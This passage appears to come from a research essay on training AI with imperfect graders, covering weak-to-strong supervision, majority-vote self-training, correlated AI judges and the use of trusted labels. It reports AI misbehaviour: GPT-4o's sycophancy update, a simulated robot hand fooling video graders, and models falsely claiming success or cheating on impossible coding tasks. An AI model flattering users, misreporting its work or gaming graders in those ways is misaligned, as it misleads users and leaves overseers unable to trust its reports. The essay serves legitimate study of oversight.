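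Wentworth pointed out that in those label experiments, no wrong digit was more common than the right one. A network could therefore learn the error and still score well, because the answer it rated most probable would still be right. Turner answered that a mistake affecting a large minority of labels is also regular and easy to describe, so if Yudkowsky's argument were correct, the experiments should have found more damage. Another comment noted that accuracy began to fall earlier than Wentworth's explanation implies.

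Wentworth has the stronger argument on this point, because when most raters share a misconception, the most common label is wrong. But a digit classifier does not search for inputs that raters misjudge, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much harm such errors do under strong optimisation.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The other half of Turner's evidence came from experiments in which one model graded another. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of human supervisors to study what would happen when people supervise models more capable than themselves.

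1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, which made it an imperfect supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers to new questions.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

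where the ceiling is the score from the third step. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none.

Burns and colleagues found that students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%.

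The students also copied the supervisor's mistakes. A student often agreed with its supervisor on more answers than the supervisor got right, so some of the shared answers must have been wrong. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about 5 points for chatbot preferences and 15 points for language questions, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

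For the language questions, Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on the student's answers being more accurate than the supervisor's, so a model that had learned the knuckle myth from its training text would become more confident in the myth.

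Wentworth and Turner read these results differently. From the published charts, Wentworth estimated that a typical supervisor was right 60% of the time, and that the student agreed with about 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student would then be wrong on 34% of all questions, including 28% where it repeated the supervisor's mistake. Wentworth concluded that copied errors were already the main obstacle to better performance. Turner pointed out that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes.

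Another commenter objected that a shared mistake is not necessarily a copied one, because both models get hard questions wrong even when each is trained on correct labels. The fair comparison is with the ceiling, which is the large model's performance after training on correct labels. If it would still be wrong on 10% of questions, poor supervision would account for 24 of the 34 points, which is less than Wentworth's 28 but still most of the error. The true figure depends on the task and on the size of both models.

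The kind of error matters at least as much as the number. In initial experiments with artificial supervisors, students outperformed their supervisor by more when its errors were harder to imitate. One participant in the exchange thought these experiments were the best reason to doubt the optimistic reading, because the student copied a great deal when it could easily predict the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues say that rewarding confidence can help even when the errors are easy to predict. Krestnikov found a similar contrast between random errors and a single false rule.

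Human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, because their training text is full of it. The student models in their experiments may have had no ready way to represent a small model's mistakes. The students' pretraining data also included human-level work on similar tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

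Later work has mostly clarified when the effect should appear. EleutherAI, a research group that ran similar experiments, observes that the effect depends on the student not becoming too good at predicting the supervisor's labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* distinguishes two benefits. A student can correct labels that the supervisor got wrong, and it can extend what it has learned to cases the supervisor was too unsure to label.

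An essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* compares the student to a reader of a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, and most typos are ungrammatical, so the reader learns the intended text. Considering only grammatical sentences would not filter out the knuckle myth if the textbook's author believed it, because the myth can be stated grammatically.

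The mathematics is simplest when a model's error is its average squared distance from the truth. Suppose the student can learn the true rule and any average of two rules that it can learn. Its error is then at most the supervisor's error minus the average squared distance between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the average squared distance between them is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student matches the supervisor exactly, that distance is zero and no improvement is guaranteed. The student improves only by failing to learn its supervisor's errors, and a misconception that many people share is one of the easiest errors to learn.

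### Answers that please and answers that are right

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

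A new reward can do this even if the old one stays in place. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish the real ones.)

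OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, as one would expect of a model trained partly on users' approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their doubts were vague, but they did not come from the same source as the reward. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

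This account is the company's own early assessment, which lists several changes that may have contributed, including the use of memory of earlier conversations. It is good evidence that user ratings can reward flattery, but it does not show how much of the flattery they caused. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

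Graders can also make mistakes because they see only part of the work. In one experiment, people judged video clips of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The graders accurately judged what was on the screen. More graders watching the same clips would have made the same mistake, which a second camera would have exposed.

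If a grader reads only an agent's final report, a false claim of success can earn as much as real success. Suppose an accepted report earns 1 point and an honest admission of failure earns 0. Training then favours the false claim over the admission. If the grader checks the full record of one report in five, and a false claim loses *x* points when caught, the false claim earns 0.8 − 0.2*x* on average. The admission earns more only if *x* is greater than 4. If the grader checks half of the reports, any penalty above 1 point is enough.

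Models do make false claims of this kind. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Both models have since been replaced, and the rates on ordinary tasks would be lower. But a grader who did not know the tasks were impossible might have rewarded many of those false reports.

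### How to make grades more accurate

Checking a source can turn a harmful grader into a useful one. Suppose a grader judges the knuckle question correctly 30% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after looking it up. If the grader looks it up in half of the cases, overall accuracy is about 63%, so the feedback rewards the correct answer more often than not. Accuracy passes 50% once the grader looks it up in about 31% of cases. Graders can therefore skip some checks, but they have to check claims they feel sure about, and graders paid per answer have little reason to do that.

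Experts make fewer of the mistakes that laypeople share. On a misconception, one specialist who is right 95% of the time is more useful than any number of graders who are right 30% of the time. But expert judgement is expensive, and questions for experts are hard to write well. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) collected long solutions to difficult problems and had experts confirm that they were correct or identify their errors. Experts also judged which items were clear enough to use, accepting all 190 mathematics items and 382 of 396 science items, but only 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 items about Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. The medical figure may be unusually low because the questions were chosen to be difficult for models.

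Unclear questions cause disagreement unrelated to the graders' skill, so developers should find these questions before comparing graders. Developers also need to allow for chance when they measure agreement. Two experts who each accept 90% of answers would agree on 82% of them even if they decided at random. If they actually agree on 90%, that is only 44% of the possible improvement over chance. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa, and it is more informative than the raw rate whenever most answers get the same verdict.

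Written criteria make graders more consistent, and requiring reasons makes their verdicts easier to check. A grader might reject the faulty voting function because a variable has a confusing name. The verdict is right, but the grader would accept the same faulty function if the variable had a clearer name. Recchia and colleagues argue that most research on helping graders has counted only right verdicts and paid too little attention to whether graders found the real error. Their programming collection includes arguments that correctly reject a program but misidentify the error, so researchers can test for this directly.

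A critique, which is a list of suspected errors written by another person or a model, can help a grader see where to look. Recchia and colleagues mention an early study in which people working with a language model judged answers better than the people or the model did alone. They also review experiments with debate, where two models argue for different answers and a judge decides. Judges reached the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing a single model randomly assigned to defend a right or wrong answer. But on harder problems, the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink, and a persuasive critique of a correct answer can mislead a grader who has no time to check it. A critique written by a model can also contain the same errors as the model under review.

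Grading some answers more than once shows where errors come from. If graders unknowingly judge the same answer again a week later and change their verdict, the cause is probably something temporary, such as tiredness. If two graders consistently differ, the cause is probably something particular to one or both of them. Neither comparison detects an error that every grader makes because an item is confusing. Blind grading, where graders don't know which model wrote an answer or what their colleagues thought of it, helps keep their mistakes independent, but it cannot remove mistakes that come from biases they already share.

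### Tasks that people judge badly

All these measures assume that somebody could recognise the right answer with enough knowledge and time. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider tasks where this may be false. They define a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" as one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even if they can't explain how. Judging what a set of experiments implies about a new theory is often fuzzy and hard to supervise. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

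The main example is research on AI safety. Some developers hope to use AI agents to find out whether the next generation of models is safe. Nobody can test this directly by giving a model the chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers use indirect tests, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the results show about safety. If people judge this badly and train agents on human approval, the agents will make mistakes that people do not notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

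Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in research by AI agents to be harder to find than those in human research, partly because training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors in the first round. If training removes only those, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. Reviewers then find 9 errors in the next round, 82% fewer than before, although the total has fallen by only half.

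Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, such as giving away the purpose of a test in a file name. They may use arguments too complex for people to follow, and they can produce more work than reviewers have time to read carefully. Their mistakes may also be more alike than people's, because they share training data and often the same parameters.

Similar mistakes make it hard to combine evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Every paper may have stated its own uncertainty correctly, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

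One reply is that human research has always contained such errors and has still made progress. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and attribute much of that progress to later experiments that exposed earlier mistakes. They doubt that this will work for the safety of very powerful systems, where the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a disaster. Their answer is weaker if smaller failures often give warning first. Several of their reasons for expecting AI mistakes to be harder to find are predictions, and many errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch.

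Another reply, suggested by the weak-to-strong results, is that a capable model might learn what its graders were trying to reward and ignore their mistakes. Turner's point that larger students copied fewer errors supports this. But Burns and colleagues needed the correct labels to tell that their students had improved, and nobody has such labels for a hard-to-supervise task. Bowkis and colleagues make the same objection to training agents on easier tasks in the hope that good judgement will carry over to harder ones.

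A third possibility is to divide a hard judgement into parts that people can assess, as debate is meant to do. Some parts would still require judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues accept that the division helps if people judge each part better than the whole. They see combining the parts as the bigger problem, because existing methods have no good way to account for uncertainties that the parts share.

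They propose testing such methods on tasks where somebody already knows the answer. Non-experts could grade work that is hard for them to check but easy for a specialist, or agents could predict the results of research completed after their training data ended. Either test would show whether a method leads people to the right verdict or only makes them more confident in a wrong one.

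## How far a small amount of ground truth can go

Experts, tests and proof checkers can score only a small share of what people ask models to do. For the rest, developers have to get more use out of the few trusted answers they have, or do without any. The easiest way to do without is to have the model generate the reference answers itself.

### Training on a model's own majority vote

*TTRL* (2025) introduced the best-known version. The model answers each question many times, typically 64, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match this majority-vote label earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Training otherwise proceeds as usual. With no other source of feedback, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

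When the most common answer to a question is wrong, the same procedure rewards the error. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the wrong answer's share can grow. A full round of training multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/λ), where λ is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If this factor is 2, the share of "yes" answers to the knuckle question rises from 70% to 82%, then 90%, then 95%. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction.

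The right answer also becomes harder to recover. Once the share of "no" answers has fallen from 30% to 5%, only 34% of groups of eight answers contain a "no", so even a perfect verifier introduced at that point would often have no correct answer to reward.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, give an example with 32 answers, of which 18 are the same wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. Under GRPO, each of the 18 has an advantage of +0.88 and each of the others has −1.13, so training penalises each right answer as much as each of the 4 other wrong ones.

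Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through this training. Across three models, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6% and rarely recovered. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but on 0.8% for a stronger Qwen model.

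The Llama model's average score nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of the losses must have been small, or large gains on other problems must have outweighed them. A developer who watched only the average would have missed the losses. Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no labels: how often the majority answer to a question changes from one step to the next. On the problems that ended badly for the Llama model, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majorities were still changing, and 3.3% once they had settled. They then reduced the rewards on unstable questions and skipped some that had settled, raising the model's average over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. But a majority that has settled on the right answer looks much like one that has settled on a wrong answer.

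When trained on larger sets of problems, the whole model can deteriorate. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems. At first it did as well as a copy trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

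*TTRL* reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model began training on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, only 37% of its majority-vote labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were. A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it still does when the label is also wrong, as long as the answer and the label differ, which *TTRL* calls a "lucky hit". *TR-ICRL* (2026) found the same effect on the same problems, with 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards correct.

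Lucky hits depend on the model's wrong answers being scattered. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 17% of the time, the right answer 5% of the time, and a different wrong answer each remaining time. The majority label is wrong, but 78% of the rewards are right. In the example from Shen and colleagues, where most of the errors coincide, only 4 of the 32 rewards are right. On the knuckle question, which has two possible answers, a wrong majority makes every reward wrong.

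The share of correct rewards also overstates how useful the rewards are. On the question where only 5% of the answers are right, a scorer that gave every answer 0 would be correct 95% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from it. The majority vote is worse because it rewards only a wrong answer. Its discrimination index on that question alone is −0.18, so training should make the right answer rarer. Lucky hits therefore cannot fully explain why models improve.

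Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. A model uses the same parameters for every question, and each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions. In the models they measured, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. One model's first batch contained 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong, and the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

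They compare the update from majority votes with the update that true labels would have given:

*G*(vote) = (1 − β) *G*(true) + *E*.

Here β is the fraction of the useful update that the wrong labels remove, and *E* is the part of the update that points in an unrelated direction. Losing a fraction β is like taking a smaller step. *E* does lasting harm only if the errors on different questions point the same way. If they point in random directions, a batch four times as large makes the useful update about four times as long but the error only about twice as long. If they share a direction, the error also grows fourfold, and increasing the batch size doesn't remove it.

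To test this, Wilson and colleagues altered the rewards on one fixed set of answers in two separate ways. In the first, they reversed some rewards at random. In the second, they reversed a similar share, but chose the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, which favours short answers on every question. The table compares the direction of each resulting update with that of the update from true labels. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means a harmful one. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

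| Source of rewards | Wrong rewards | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Reversals by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Reversals by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Reversals by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

When a fifth of the rewards were wrong, the direction stayed intact if the errors were random reversals, but was nearly destroyed if they came from the length rule. Majority-vote errors affected it much as random errors did.

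Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, though they trained only on mathematics. This is plausible because the true answer to a question about a myth is usually that something does not happen. On questions where the majority is wrong, training would therefore mostly reward confirming the claim, which, much like the length rule, is a single habit rewarded on many questions.

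Even in mathematics, true labels gave better results than majority-vote labels. After 20 steps of training, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 26 points with true labels and 24 with majority-vote labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 had risen by 9.9 points with true labels and only 2.6 with majority-vote labels, so the model's gain from training on its own votes was mostly in consistency.

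Twenty steps is also well short of the point where He and colleagues saw their most stable runs collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than random errors would, and suggest that returning to the same questions could make this worse. However, He and colleagues found that training for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems was stable, although the model saw each problem many times, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. They think a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong even improved scores on other tests.

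### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer who distrusts a model's opinion of its own answers might ask several other models to judge them instead. This helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families differed. In the main test, the judges looked at 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

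If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

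The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy and using a standard statistical method for combining labels. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even with the correct answers available for tuning. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since the reference answers were the majority view on sentences that people often dispute. But the corresponding figure for human labellers was 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people's errors overlapped less than the models' did.

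Newer and better judges still share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Leading judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google did. Weaker open models made quite different mistakes, and adding five of them to six leading models doubled the number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But because the weaker models were often wrong, that mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three judges from different companies, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

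Counting votes more cleverly can't correct an error that most judges share. If 70% of judges say that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, a method that uses only their votes has to give the same answer whether they are right or wrong, so it will be wrong in one of those cases. Methods that don't use trusted labels therefore rely on an extra assumption, usually that most judges are right, which is false when a misconception is popular.

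Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about majority votes over a model's own answers. They separate the chance that the vote misses the model's most probable answer from the chance that this answer is wrong. Sampling more answers reduces only the first chance.

### Where to spend a few trusted labels

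One trusted answer to the knuckle question is enough to tell the two worlds apart. But a developer with 10,000 questions and money for only 2,000 expert answers has to choose which questions to ask.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that wrong majority labels cause the collapse. Models trained on all their majority labels improved and then deteriorated, while models trained with the wrong labels masked out remained stable. They then supplied true labels for a limited number of questions. Training still collapsed when they chose the questions at random or by how the model's answers were distributed, but not when they chose the questions where the true label would change the advantages most.

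They measure that change as the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed from the true label and one from the majority label. With 32 answers again, the distance is 0 if the majority is right, so an expert's answer adds nothing. If the majority is wrong and none of the 32 answers is right, the distance is 5.7, because the true label only cancels a harmful update. It rises to 10.6 in the example with 18 wrong answers and 10 right ones, because the true label also creates a useful update. The best questions to label are those where the model already gives the right answer fairly often but a wrong answer is more common.

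Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding by saying that true labels for 20% of problems prevent collapse when the problems are targeted, but not when they are chosen at random. However, the comparison between targeted and random labels used the distance itself, which nobody can compute without knowing the true answer. The 20% budget comes from a practical version, in which small classifiers use the model's answers to estimate which majorities are unreliable and how much a true label would change. With that budget, the practical version did better than majority voting alone and came much closer to the results of training on true labels throughout.

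A small number of trusted labels can work where sparse corrections in training text fail, because a trusted label replaces the false signal on its question. All 32 answers to that question then receive the right score, however common the error is. A corrective passage is only added to the training text, where the hundreds of false passages remain.

Random labels probably do so little because most of them confirm majority answers that were already right. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) measured how often the majority answer is wrong in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, and Gupta and Joshi give their figure for MATH-500 as about 26% of questions. At that rate, labeling a random 20% of the questions would leave 21% of all questions with a wrong label, while labeling only questions whose majority answer is wrong would leave 6%. Popular misconceptions are likely to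 be harder to target than mistakes in mathematics, because a classifier that uses only the model's answers may classify a myth the model states confidently as a well-known fact. Shen and colleagues raise a similar objection, that signals taken from the model may share its biases.

A program can take the expert's place where it can check an answer. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the model's majority vote supplies an answer and the proof checker Lean determines whether it earns a reward, so only one answer per question needs a proof. If Lean cannot confirm the answer, the method discards the majority label and uses a substitute reward that averages zero. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training on true labels for three models. One of them averaged 35.40 on nine tests, against 35.56 with true labels. A wrong answer gets no reward for being popular, although it could still pass if the question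 is translated incorrectly into formal language.

The check does not have to be very reliable if it adds votes instead of deciding alone. Liao and colleagues had a language model turn each solution into a short program, ran the program, and gave extra votes to answers that its output confirmed. Suppose a confirmed answer counts three times in the example with 18 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and the check confirms 8 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. The right answer then wins 26 votes to 24. Gupta and Joshi note that the check's precision was only 25% to 39% in practice. Weighted voting still beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using the same check as a strict filter did harm.

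Shen and colleagues used 130 questions with known answers to train a judge model to recognise when a majority answer was wrong or a minority answer was right. The judge then corrected the rewards on 370 other questions. On one set of 92,160 answers, it removed 73% of the undeserved rewards. It also rejected some right answers, so wrong rewards fell by only about a third overall, from 5,100 to 3,365. The corrections raised the accuracy of the model trained on these rewards by less than one point, though that was two-thirds of what true labels would have added.

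### Correcting a biased grader from a small sample

Developers can also use trusted labels to measure the bias of a cheap source of labels, and so keep using that source. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (2018), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues train a classifier on the untrusted labels, then run it on a small set of examples with known answers to build a table of how often each true answer gets each label. They then train a second classifier on all the data. For examples with untrusted labels, they use the table to convert the classifier's predictions of the true answer into predictions of the untrusted label, which they compare with the label given.

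Suppose the trusted examples show that labellers say "yes" 90% of the time when the answer is yes and 30% of the time when it is no. If the second classifier gives "yes" a probability of *q*, it should expect a share of "yes" labels equal to

0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*).

When 55% of the labels for a kind of question are "yes", an ordinary classifier learns 55% and answers "yes", while the corrected one solves the equation, gets 42%, and answers "no".

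The method fails on the knuckle question, where 70% of the labels are "yes" and the equation gives 67%, so the corrected answer is still wrong. The table is based on the assumption that errors depend only on the true answer. It therefore uses an error rate of 30% when the truth is "no", but 70% of the labels on this question are wrong. Cai and colleagues' similar correction for rewards has the same weakness. A separate table for medical myths would help, but making one would require trusted answers about those myths.

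Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published the other method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It corrects an average instead of individual labels. Suppose an AI grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check 200 of these, chosen at random. The AI grader passed 82% of the 200, and the experts pass 70%. On the sample, then, the grader was too generous by 12 points, and subtracting this from its overall figure gives

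80% − (82% − 70%) = 68%.

The experts' figure of 70% would also be a fair estimate. The correction improves on it by using the other 9,800 answers. The grader passed slightly more of the sample than of the full set, which suggests the sample was slightly better than average.

How much the correction helps depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree. If they disagree on 16% of the sample, the 95% margin of error is about 5.3 points for the corrected estimate and 6.4 for the experts alone. In that case, the 10,000 AI grades add as much precision as about 80 more expert checks. If they disagree on more than about 22%, the experts' figure alone is more precise. The uncorrected 80% has a margin of only 0.8 points, which makes it look far more trustworthy than it is. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction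 can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

The calculation assumes that the 200 answers are a random sample of the 10,000, that the experts are right, and that the grader grades the 200 the same way as the rest. If the developer picked answers that were easy to check, the 12 points might not apply to the rest. If the experts believe the myth about knuckles, the corrected estimate will include their error. The margins also assume that the 200 answers are independent, which they would not be if many responded to the same question.

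A corrected average is of limited use in training because it does not show which answers are wrong. Subtracting 12 points from every reward changes nothing under GRPO, which compares each answer with the average of its group. To change what the model learns, the developer needs to know where the grader is too generous. Dividing the 200 checks among 20 kinds of question leaves ten for each, with a margin of error of more than 20 points. The method is better suited to checking whether a model has really improved. An AI grader's scores may rise during training while the experts' scores do not, and having experts grade a fresh random sample at the end would reveal this.

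### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Developers could also concentrate ground truth on tasks where it is easy to obtain and hope that the benefits carry over to other tasks. Within a subject, they often do. Wilson and colleagues tested their model on 66 hard problems that it never saw in training and on which its majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 training steps on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance would explain. Shen and colleagues trained a judge on one collection of mathematics problems and used it on another, where it raised the share of correct rewards from 61% to 89%.

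How training on one subject affects a model's abilities in others seems to depend on the training method. Maggie Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their other abilities, while those fine-tuned on worked solutions often lost some. Faulty rewards can also harm performance on subjects outside the training. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Cai and colleagues, uncorrected verifier errors lowered a small model's score from 73.9 to 43.9 on a test of school science, a subject it was not trained on.

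All these results come from tests with answer keys, since researchers need a key to measure the transfer easily. The evidence on open-ended work is thinner and less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading judges, which were right on 92% of general comparisons but only 71% of comparisons about safety, where their errors were just as strongly correlated. The safety labels may be less reliable, but a judge's accuracy on one kind of question is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

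An AI judge can also score open-ended work with a rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues used a strong judge to train a model this way. The judge applied the criteria well, and the share of criteria it wrongly marked as met did not grow, whereas it had grown with a weaker judge. Yet when other AI judges compared the answers without seeing the criteria, they preferred the model from before this training on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges may share errors of their own, so the figure needs the same correction as any other AI grade. Experts who have not seen the criteria could compare the two models' answers on 200 randomly chosen prompts, which would show whether the training improved the answers or only made them meet more of the criteria.
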